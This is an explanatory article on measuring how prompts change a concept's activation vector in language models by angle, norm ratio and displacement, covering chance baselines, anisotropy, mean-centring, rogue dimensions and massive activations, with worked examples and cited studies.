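# Comparing a concept's activation vector across prompts by angle and norm

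## Angle and norm ratio between two activation vectors

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which depends on the surrounding text. "Violin" in a sentence about concert halls and "violin" in a sentence about woodworking give two different vectors. To measure how far a prompt has changed a representation, researchers usually report the angle between the two vectors, often as its cosine, the ratio of their lengths, or both. These measures have the same geometric meaning in any number of dimensions. Whether they also measure a change in the concept depends on how the researcher chose the vectors and how the model's activations are distributed.

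### Where the vectors come from

The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Braun (2025) describes how they process text in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a number from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix, which works as a lookup table, replaces that number with a vector. A stack of layers then changes the vector's entries but not how many there are, and the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Any text therefore produces a grid of vectors, one for each token position at each layer.

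Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and both work by addition. If h(ℓ) stands for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for this running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

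The rest of the prompt affects a token's activation vector through attention. Attention uses the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward network processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The token "violin" starts from the same embedding in every prompt, apart from any information about position, and attention then adds information from the tokens before it. We call each prompt, template or context a condition. One concept under ten conditions has ten vectors at every layer.

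### Concept states and concept directions

Two quite different objects go by the name of a concept's representation, and it matters which of them a study compares.

A concept state is a concept's raw activation vector in one condition. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses these states. To extract one for "violin", a researcher gives the model the neutral sentence "Thinking of the following concept: violin." and stores a middle layer's vector at the word's token, or the average over its tokens if the tokenizer splits the word. Repeating this with "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of violin." gives the word's state in a second condition. Other studies read the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer.

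Computing a concept direction takes many examples. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) extract one for truth in *Representations in Motion*. Suppose a researcher has a few hundred statements, half of them true. The model reads each one after an instruction to answer honestly, and the researcher stores the activation vector at one fixed layer and token position. The researcher then averages the vectors for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones. The resulting vector points from the false cluster to the true one. Repeating the procedure with an instruction to lie gives a second vector, and Yang and colleagues take the cosine between the two. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) made a similar comparison earlier, using the weights of linear classifiers (probes) instead of differences of means.

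Comparing states can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing directions, even for the same prompt. In a model with two-dimensional activations, for example, true statements might average (20, 1) and false ones (20, −1) under the honest prompt. If the lying prompt swaps these averages, the average state of a true statement turns by only 5.7°, with a cosine of 0.995 and no change in length. But the concept direction, which is the true average minus the false one, reverses from (0, 2) to (0, −2), with a cosine of −1. Conversely, a prompt that adds the same vector to every activation shifts every state but leaves the concept direction unchanged.

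### Cosine, norm ratio and displacement

Let a be the vector in the reference condition and b the vector in another condition, each with d entries. The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length, or Euclidean norm, ‖a‖ is the square root of a·a. The cosine is

cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and its arccosine is the angle θ. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. The norm ratio is q = ‖b‖ / ‖a‖. The displacement is the vector b − a.

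The same change in cosine corresponds to a larger change in angle near 1 than near 0. A fall from 1 to 0.99 corresponds to 8.1°, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 to just over half a degree. Papers that report "0.99" and "8 degrees" have therefore found the same thing, though the first sounds like no change.

Angle and norm ratio together fix the length of the displacement. Multiplying out (b − a)·(b − a) gives

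‖b − a‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

Subtract 2‖a‖‖b‖ from the right-hand side and add it back, and the terms regroup as

‖b − a‖² = (‖b‖ − ‖a‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ).

The first term vanishes when the lengths are equal, the last when the directions are. Dividing the earlier line by ‖a‖² and taking the square root gives the relative displacement,

‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖ = √(1 + q² − 2q cos θ),

which is the quantity Hu and colleagues compute for each word, with the neutral template as the reference.

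Suppose a has length 20 and b has length 25, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. The angle is 36.9° and q is 1.25. The squared displacement is 5² + 2·20·25·0.2 = 25 + 200 = 225, where 25 comes from the change in length and 200 from the angle. The displacement is therefore 15, or 0.75 of the reference length. These lengths are realistic for a small model. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) gives 15 to 25 as the typical range of norms in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, an open model with 1,024 dimensions.

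The displacement alone would not have revealed that split. Starting from the same vector of length 20, all four of these changes cover a distance of 15:

| Length of b | Norm ratio q | Cosine | Angle | Squared units from length | Squared units from angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.719 | 44.0° | 0 | 225 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.800 | 36.9° | 25 | 200 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.896 | 26.4° | 100 | 125 |
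| 35 | 1.75 | 1.000 | 0° | 225 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows show the two kinds of change that Vardhan and Teja compare in their experiments. They rotate a vector without changing its length, or change its length without rotating it, and keep the distance between the original and changed vectors the same in both cases. For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, a 14.4° rotation is matched with a 25 per cent change in length.

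Splitting the displacement into an angle and a norm ratio is a way of describing it and does not imply two separate processes. In coordinates, the worked case is a = (20, 0) and b = (20, 15), so the displacement is (0, 15), at right angles to a. A layer that adds this one vector to the residual stream makes a single change that both rotates the activation vector and increases its norm. The relative displacement also depends on which vector is the reference. With b as the reference, q becomes 0.8 and the relative displacement becomes 0.6, while the angle stays at 36.9°.

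The angle and norm ratio also don't show the direction in which the vector moved. Suppose the example has a third dimension, so that a = (20, 0, 0) and b = (20, 15, 0), and another prompt gives c = (20, 0, 15). Then b and c have the same angle to a and the same norm ratio, but their displacements from a are perpendicular, and the angle between b and c is about 50°. To find out whether two prompts change a concept's vector in the same way, researchers have to compare the displacement vectors themselves.

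### The cosine of unrelated vectors

A cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what cosine unrelated vectors would have. Suppose the directions of a and b are drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that a points along the first one and scale b to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of b. The squares of b's d entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a typical size of 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, describes this geometrically: if a is the north pole, nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator.

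Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, calculates that the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.051 for sentence embeddings with 384 dimensions, or 2.9° to either side of a right angle. With 4,096 dimensions it shrinks to 0.016, or 0.9°. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the gap between the angle and 90°, in radians and multiplied by √(d−2), approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows. By this measure, a cosine of only 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six standard deviations from zero, and almost any pair of activations would count as strikingly similar.

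Near-orthogonality requires independent vectors whose entries average zero, and the entries of raw activations do not. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) claims near-orthogonality for embeddings only after dominant mean effects are removed. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the mean cosine of random pairs in language models with between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions, for which 1/√d is between 0.014 and 0.031. At the layers where different languages shared the most, the mean cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.9 between two activation vectors for the same word could therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated words at that layer. The useful reference point is the baseline cosine, the average cosine between activation vectors of unrelated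 inputs, which must be measured separately for each model and layer.

Concept directions are less affected by this because the subtraction cancels whatever the two classes have in common. But they may still not behave like random vectors in d dimensions. If activations vary along only 100 of 4,096 dimensions, and equally along each, the chance cosine is about 0.1 rather than 0.016.

### Two meanings of anisotropy

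Researchers call such departures from an even spread anisotropy, and they use the word in two senses.

A model's activation vectors are anisotropic, in one sense of the term, if they share a direction, which happens when their mean is far from zero. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures this with the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs and with the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. Both are near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when their directions cancel out. If all the vectors have the same length, the average cosine is the square of the mean-norm ratio, so an average cosine of 0.86 corresponds to a mean vector about 93 per cent as long as each activation vector.

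The other sense of isotropy concerns variance. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, so the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. The definition does not depend on the mean. The paper's measure, also called IsoScore, runs from 0 to 1, and a set of vectors spread evenly over k of n dimensions scores (k − 1)/(n − 1).

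"Anisotropic" can mean that the vectors share a nonzero mean, as in a round cloud far from the origin, or that their variance differs by direction, as in a thin, elongated cloud centred on the origin. Rudman and colleagues hold that only the second should be called anisotropy. They generated two-dimensional clouds centred on zero, with the variance along one axis equal to, 3 times and 75 times that along the other, and all three were perfectly isotropic as measured by the average random cosine. A later paper, *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), also objects that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 for zero-mean data, whatever the shape of the cloud.

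The two properties also vary separately in real models. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, computed the average pairwise cosine and IsoScore for 30 languages in nine open models. Halfway up Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine tended to be lower for languages with more available text, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The correlation between IsoScore and the amount of text at the same layer was 0.06.

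### What the comparison assumes

To read an angle and a norm ratio as the amount by which a concept has changed, one has to grant five things.

Both vectors must come from the same layer and from comparable token positions. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and Braun reports that earlier layers tend to hold more syntactic and local information than later ones, so a comparison across layers mixes the effect of depth with that of the prompt. Hu and colleagues put the word just before the final full stop in every template, though their longer templates still place more tokens in front of it.

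The angle and norm ratio are both measured from the zero vector, so they are meaningful only if the origin is. Subtracting (18, 0) from both vectors in the worked case leaves the displacement at 15 but raises the angle from 36.9° to 82.4° and the norm ratio from 1.25 to 7.6. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's mean activation vector has entries from −32.36 to 198.19, so its activations are centered far from zero.

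The dot product weights all coordinates equally, so comparing vectors by angle and norm assumes that they deserve equal weight. In theory, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do stand out in practice and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A few very large coordinates can then determine the cosine, so some researchers use a different inner product.

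Sampling error must be small compared with the reported difference. A concept direction is the difference between two averages over a finite set of examples, so two estimates from different examples will differ by some angle even under the same prompt. A concept state has no such error for a fixed text, but it depends on the wording of the template, which is one choice among many.

Finally, the concept must be the same in both conditions. When Yang and colleagues used questions that their model reliably got wrong, true and false statements separated less cleanly and lay along curves in the later layers. They concluded that a single direction was no longer well defined there. Even where the direction is well defined, its sign depends on how statements are labeled. Yang and colleagues sort them by whether they are in fact true. Sorting them by the model's answers instead would flip the sign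 of the direction, and therefore of the cosine, under a lying prompt that the model always obeys.

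## The same word in different sentences, and the cosine expected by chance

Older language systems stored one fixed vector per word. ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019, replaced these fixed vectors with ones that depend on context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors differ between sentences, and needed a chance baseline to interpret the result.

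BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, and Ethayarajh used 12-layer versions of both. ELMo has two layers of an older, recurrent design. The sentences came from sentence-similarity benchmarks, in which the same words appear in different contexts. "Dog", for example, appears in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts.

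If a word occurs in n sentences and x₁, …, xₙ are its activation vectors at one layer, its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different sentences:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ).

Each sentence is a condition here, and none serves as the reference. A self-similarity of 1 means that context does not change the vector's direction.

Ethayarajh measured the baseline by averaging the cosine between randomly drawn words in different contexts, separately for each layer. It was close to zero only in ELMo's input layer, whose vectors depend on a word's spelling alone. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, where the vectors of any two words point in nearly the same direction. A self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context has little effect if the baseline were 0, but with a baseline of 0.99 it would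 mean that a word's vectors differ more from each other than those of random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from the self-similarity at every layer.

The adjusted self-similarity tended to fall from lower to higher layers in all three models, and was lowest in GPT-2. Function words, including "and", "of" and "the" in ELMo, had some of the lowest values. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its number of senses does. The baseline mattered even more for a second measure, the average cosine between the words of a sentence and the sentence's mean vector. In GPT-2 this average was about as high as the baseline, so subtracting the baseline left almost nothing. Without the subtraction, the value of about 0.6 in the middle layers would have looked like strong similarity between words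 that share a sentence.

### What a shared mean does to the cosine and the norm ratio

A baseline far above zero means that the vectors have a large part in common. Write each activation vector at a layer as m + r, where m is the mean over many inputs and r is the remainder for one input. Suppose that all remainders have the same length ρ and are perpendicular to m. For two vectors a and b whose remainders have a cosine of c,

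a·b = ‖m‖² + cρ²  and  ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = ‖m‖² + ρ²,

so that

cos θ = (‖m‖² + cρ²) / (‖m‖² + ρ²).

The remainders of unrelated inputs have an average cosine of 0, so the baseline is B = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ρ²). The other fraction, ρ² / (‖m‖² + ρ²), is then 1 − B, and the observed cosine becomes

cos θ = B + c(1 − B),  which gives  c = (cos θ − B) / (1 − B).

An observed cosine of 0.9 can therefore correspond to very different relations between the remainders:

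| Baseline B | Observed cosine | Observed minus B | Cosine of remainders c | Angle of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 29° |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −1 | 180° |

If two activation vectors share a large mean, their cosine can be close to 1 even when the parts specific to each input point in opposite directions. Suppose the mean m has length 10 and the remainders after subtracting it are opposite vectors of length 1, as in (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine between the raw vectors is 99/101, or 0.98, and the angle is 11.4°.

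The mean distorts the norm ratio in the same way. If the mean has length 10 and the remainders are perpendicular to it with lengths 1 and 3, the full vectors have lengths √101 and √109. Their ratio is 1.04, so a threefold difference between the remainders becomes a 4 per cent difference between the full vectors. If the remainders are also perpendicular to each other, the raw cosine is 0.953, so the full vectors are 17.6° apart while the remainders are 90° apart.

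Suppose a researcher finds that the activation vectors for harmful and harmless prompts have cosines above 0.99 at nearly every layer of a model but clearly differ in norm. If unrelated prompts also have a cosine of 0.99 in that model, the high cosines provide almost no information about direction, so the researcher can't conclude that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts by norm alone.

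### Subtraction, rescaling and centring

Ethayarajh's subtraction gives cos θ − B, which equals c(1 − B), so the same c gives a smaller result where B is higher. The adjusted value cannot exceed 1 − B, which is about 0.4 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and almost 0 in the last. An adjusted self-similarity near zero was therefore unavoidable in the last layer, however similar a word's remainders were, so it is weak evidence for Ethayarajh's description of the vectors there as almost maximally specific to their context. A decline between layers 2 and 8 is better evidence, because the baseline is roughly constant over that range.

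Dividing by 1 − B removes this ceiling. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use this rescaling in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* to study questions that mix English with another language. They average the activation vectors over each question's tokens and estimate B at each layer from random pairs of English questions with different answers. For each mixed question, they compute the rescaled cosine with its all-English version and subtract the rescaled cosine with its version in the other language. A positive result means the mixed question is closer to its English version.

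In a difference like this, B cancels from the numerator and leaves (s₁ − s₂)/(1 − B), where s₁ and s₂ are the two raw cosines. Rescaling multiplies the gap by 1.25 at a baseline of 0.2 and by 100 at 0.99. Park and colleagues used raw differences for their layer-by-layer plot because rescaling can exaggerate the lower layers, where B is close to 1. Their averages over the upper half of the layers include one outlier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored −1.01 on questions with non-English grammar and English words inserted. Nine other models scored between −0.08 and −0.45 on those questions. A baseline near 1 could produce such an outlier, but this model's answers also deteriorated more than any other's on those questions, so the shift may be partly real.

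Small errors in the baseline also change c substantially when the cosines are near 1. With an observed cosine of 0.995, c is 0.58 if the baseline is 0.988 and 0.375 if the baseline is 0.992.

The formula also assumes that the remainders are equally long. The earlier pair of vectors with perpendicular remainders of lengths 1 and 3 has a raw cosine of 0.953. If most inputs at this layer have remainders of length 1, B is 0.990 and rescaling gives −3.7, although the correct value is 0. Ethayarajh's hypothetical word, with a self-similarity of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.99, would rescale to −4. A cosine cannot be below −1, so a value that low shows that the model of a common mean and equally long remainders does not fit the pair.

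Centring avoids this problem. The researcher subtracts m from both vectors, then computes the cosine and norm ratio of the remainders. In the example, the cosine is 0 and the norm ratio is 3. Centring requires the vectors themselves, so a reader who has only a published cosine and baseline must use rescaling instead. It also requires an estimate of m, but a rough one is often enough. Averaging the vectors from 100 unrelated inputs gives an estimate whose error is about a tenth as long as a remainder. This error raises the average cosine between unrelated remainders by only about 0.01.

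### Baselines in newer models

More recent measurements cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1:

| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | last tokens of different prompts | about 0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | last tokens of different prompts | about 0.8 |
| XGLM-4.5B | random activation vectors, ten languages | 0.90 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | random activation vectors, ten languages | 0.95 |
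| Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B, OPT-6.7B | random activation vectors, ten languages | 0.99 |
| Mamba-130M | final states of different sentences | 0.9999 |

The values for Llama, Mistral and Pythia come from Schulte and Rügamer (2026), *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They ran 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text through each model and compared the activation vectors at the last token. The average cosine hardly changed from layer to layer, but they left out the final layer. All three models have 4,096 dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the gap between 0.2 and 0.8. Even 0.2 is almost 13 times the typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

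The middle rows, which cover five multilingual and English-centred models, come from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which used 5,000 random pairs per layer. A cosine of 0.9 between two activations of a word is far above the table's baseline for Llama but below its baseline for Qwen3-8B.

Part of the spread in the table may come from the choice of pairs. Schulte and Rügamer found that cosines stayed flat through the layers of Llama, and they point out that another group found them rising. The other group had compared tokens within one prompt, which share their context. The baseline for a comparison across prompts should therefore use unrelated words at the same position in the same templates. This baseline can also differ between conditions at a single layer, as Meyer and Buys found between languages in the models they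 examined.

Unlike a transformer, Mamba folds each token in turn into a running state of fixed size. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) report an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states of different sentences, an angle of 0.8°. They trained a small classifier on these states to recognise grammatical sentences, and it put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. They attribute this to the states' nearly constant direction.

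Wagh and Singh's other results make that explanation doubtful. On a different set of sentences, vectors taken from the model's outputs every 32 tokens also had an average cosine of 0.9999, yet a classifier trained on vectors of that kind learned the grammar task to some extent. The final states had a slightly lower average on the same set, 0.9992. A shared mean makes the raw cosine uninformative, but it doesn't necessarily remove information, since a classifier can learn to offset a constant. The average cosine also depended heavily on the choice of sentences. When they averaged the outputs over all tokens, it was 0.45 for ten sentences on unrelated subjects and 0.997 for a standard benchmark. All of these results come from one model with 130 million parameters.

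### Where the shared mean comes from

Researchers disagree about whether transformers must have a large shared mean. An older explanation is that the mean comes from rare words. In training, the cross-entropy loss raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all others. Rare tokens are nearly always among the others, so training keeps pushing their embeddings in the same direction, and the vectors drift together. Work from 2021 found that subtracting the mean left the representations almost isotropic.

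In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this explanation on models that rare tokens should not affect. They measured average cosines in four models that build their representations from characters or bytes, and found significant anisotropy in at least one layer of each. In every speech model they tested, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Results varied more among image transformers. MiT appeared isotropic, and ViT had low averages in every layer. Most convolutional image models, which have no attention, were isotropic.

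Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause inside attention, which scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In an untrained transformer layer, the output vectors had a slightly higher average cosine than the input vectors. Adding a common vector to all inputs made attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. Across checkpoints saved while training a BERT model, the mean query and the mean key gradually lined up, in either the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. They suggest that training favors sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it.

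They describe this evidence as correlational and do not claim to have shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Alignment between the mean query and the mean key cannot sharpen attention by itself, because their dot product adds the same amount to every score, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax weights. Any sharpening must come from differences between the keys along the direction of the mean query.

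Godey and colleagues also argue that if drift explained anisotropy, the average cosine should rise and fall with the length of the mean vector from layer to layer. In several models, including the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base, they found no significant correlation. But B depends on the length of the mean relative to the remainders. If both grow at the same rate, the mean gets longer and B stays the same, which fits what Schulte and Rügamer saw in Llama, where the vectors grew from layer to layer at a constant average cosine. The mean-norm ratio of *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* would be a better test, because it is a relative measure. Godey and colleagues have also changed their reading of the correlations. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they wrote that drift could explain anisotropy in some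 convolutional models but not in image transformers, which is nearly the reverse of what they reported in 2024.

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They attributed this to the final layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector just before the model computes its predictions. This seems to contradict the average cosine of 0.8 that Schulte and Rügamer measured in Pythia-6.9B, but Schulte and Rügamer left out the final layer because this normalisation changes the vectors so drastically. The two results can both hold if the shared mean persists through the earlier layers and the final normalisation removes it. Comparisons of vectors from Pythia's middle layers would then need a correction, even if the model's final vectors need none.

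The word "inherent" looks too strong in any case. MiT has attention without noticeable anisotropy, and Mamba has extreme anisotropy without attention.

### Which mean to subtract

When the same words appear under several prompts, a researcher can subtract either the pooled mean, taken over all prompts and words, or a separate mean for each prompt, and this choice can reverse the result.

Suppose the pooled mean is (10, 0, 0). Prompt A adds (0, 2, 0) to the activation vector of every word, prompt B adds (0, −2, 0), and the word "violin" contributes (0, 0, 1) under both. The vector for "violin" is then (10, 2, 1) under prompt A and (10, −2, 1) under prompt B.

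| Treatment | "Violin" under A | "Violin" under B | Cosine | Angle | Length of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 2, 1) | (10, −2, 1) | 0.92 | 22.5° | 4 |
| Subtract pooled mean | (0, 2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | −0.60 | 126.9° | 4 |
| Subtract each prompt's mean | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0° | 0 |

Subtracting the pooled mean removes what all activations have in common but keeps the shift that a prompt gives to every word. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt removes that shift too, leaving only the word's position relative to the other words. All three cosines are correct. The cosine of −0.60 measures whether the prompt changes the activation vector at the word's position, and the cosine of 1.00 measures whether it changes "violin" differently from other words. For a claim about one concept, the second measure is usually the relevant one. Concept directions don't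 require this choice because a shared shift cancels out of them.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* compares languages rather than prompts. For one of its measures, it subtracts a pooled mean, the average over all tokens and languages at each layer, and then checks whether a token's nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages. Subtracting a separate mean for each language would have removed that language's offset, which is part of what separates the languages.

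Subtracting a mean for each prompt requires enough words, and the same words under every prompt. With a single word, the mean is the word's own vector, so subtracting it leaves zero. With ten unrelated words, the remainders must add up to zero, so the average cosine between two different words is about −0.11 instead of the expected 0. If prompt A's mean comes from musical instruments and prompt B's from animals, the comparison includes the difference between the two sets of words, which looks like an effect of the prompts.

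Neither mean corrects for uneven variance. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have a baseline of 0.99, and centring would bring the average cosine close to zero in both. But at the layer where languages share the most, two dimensions account for 98 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. If Qwen3-8B's variance were split equally between those two dimensions and absent elsewhere, the cosine between unrelated centred vectors would average zero but have a typical size of 0.71. A centred cosine of 0.7 could then easily arise by chance in Qwen3-8B but would be very unlikely to in OPT-6.7B.

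## When a few coordinates decide the cosine and the norm

A single large coordinate can give two activation vectors a high cosine even when their other coordinates are unrelated. For example, a and b might each have 1,000 coordinates, one of which equals 100 in both vectors, while the other 999 contain unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The products of the noise entries nearly cancel, so the dot product is about 100², or 10,000. Each squared length is about 10,000 + 999, so the cosine is about 10,000/10,999, or 0.91.

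If those 999 coordinates are now identical in the two vectors and the large one falls from 100 in a to 50 in b, the dot product is 5,000 + 999 = 5,999 and the lengths are 104.9 and 59.2. The cosine is therefore 0.97 and the norm ratio 0.56. A researcher who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the second prompt nearly halved the strength of the whole representation, when it changed only one coordinate.

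| Other 999 coordinates | Large coordinate in a and b | Cosine | Norm ratio | Cosine without it | Norm ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 100 and 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| identical | 100 and 50 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Such coordinates exist in real models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named them rogue dimensions and measured how much of the cosine depends on them.

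### One contribution per coordinate

Because the dot product is a sum over coordinates, coordinate i contributes aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) to the cosine. In the first example above, the large coordinate contributes 0.91 and the other 999 together contribute about zero. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. These averages add up to the baseline cosine, so dividing each one by the baseline gives that coordinate's share.

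They studied four transformers from 2018 and 2019, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. These are the shares at the layer where each model's baseline was highest:

| Model and layer | Baseline cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
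| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems with one fixed vector per word, no coordinate had a share much above a tenth. The rogue dimensions have averages far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08.

A coordinate can raise every cosine without changing which pairs look more similar than others. If it had the same large value at every token, it would add roughly a constant to each cosine, and the differences between pairs would come from the other coordinates. To test whether this happens, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs and correlated them with the originals. After they removed one coordinate, the squared correlation was 0.05 in BERT's layer 11 and 0.03 in XLNet's last layer, so different pairs now looked similar. In GPT-2's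 last layer, it was 0.82 after they removed the top coordinate and 0.23 after they removed the top three. The top coordinate supplied three quarters of the baseline in that layer, but the next two had far more influence on which pairs looked similar.

With five coordinates removed, the baseline was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models. Without those coordinates, a word's vectors were also more similar to each other than random words' vectors were in every layer, which undermines Ethayarajh's conclusion that the vectors in GPT-2's last layer are almost entirely specific to their context.

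### Model behavior and human judgements

It would be reasonable for the cosine to depend mainly on these coordinates if the model's predictions did too. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine changed almost nothing. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where zeroing one of these coordinates often had more effect than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was still out of proportion to the coordinate's share of the cosine.

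These coordinates tracked position and punctuation, and their values were often extreme at the first token and at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

The simplest correction is standardisation. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts its mean over a large sample of text and divides by its standard deviation:

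zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

To test whether standardisation helps, Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 word pairs from four collections that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, computed the cosine for each pair and correlated the cosines with the ratings. Standardisation raised the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, cosines from the last layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, and sometimes better.

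Centring alone also helped in most layers. It failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have large means and also vary enormously from token to token. Replacing each entry by its rank within the vector gave significant, though often smaller, gains in all layers, and it needs no statistics from other text.

These results support standardisation when comparing different words. They support it less directly when comparing one word across prompts, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the variation that this comparison is meant to measure.

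### Massive activations

Large values can also occur at just a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at one layer of a short sentence are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

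These large activations occupy the same two coordinates in every text, but the tokens where they appear depend on the model. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or newline. Mixtral-8x7B has them at delimiters and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

A rogue dimension, by contrast, is large at most tokens. Using an earlier definition from research on model compression, Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates with widespread large values in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these had massive activations. The distinction is less clear in GPT-2. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that certain coordinates of GPT2-Medium are large at every position and most extreme at the first.

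Rogue dimensions and massive activations distort comparisons differently. A rogue dimension affects nearly every vector, so it shows up in the baseline cosine. A massive activation can be absent from a baseline measured at ordinary words but still determine the result for one template.

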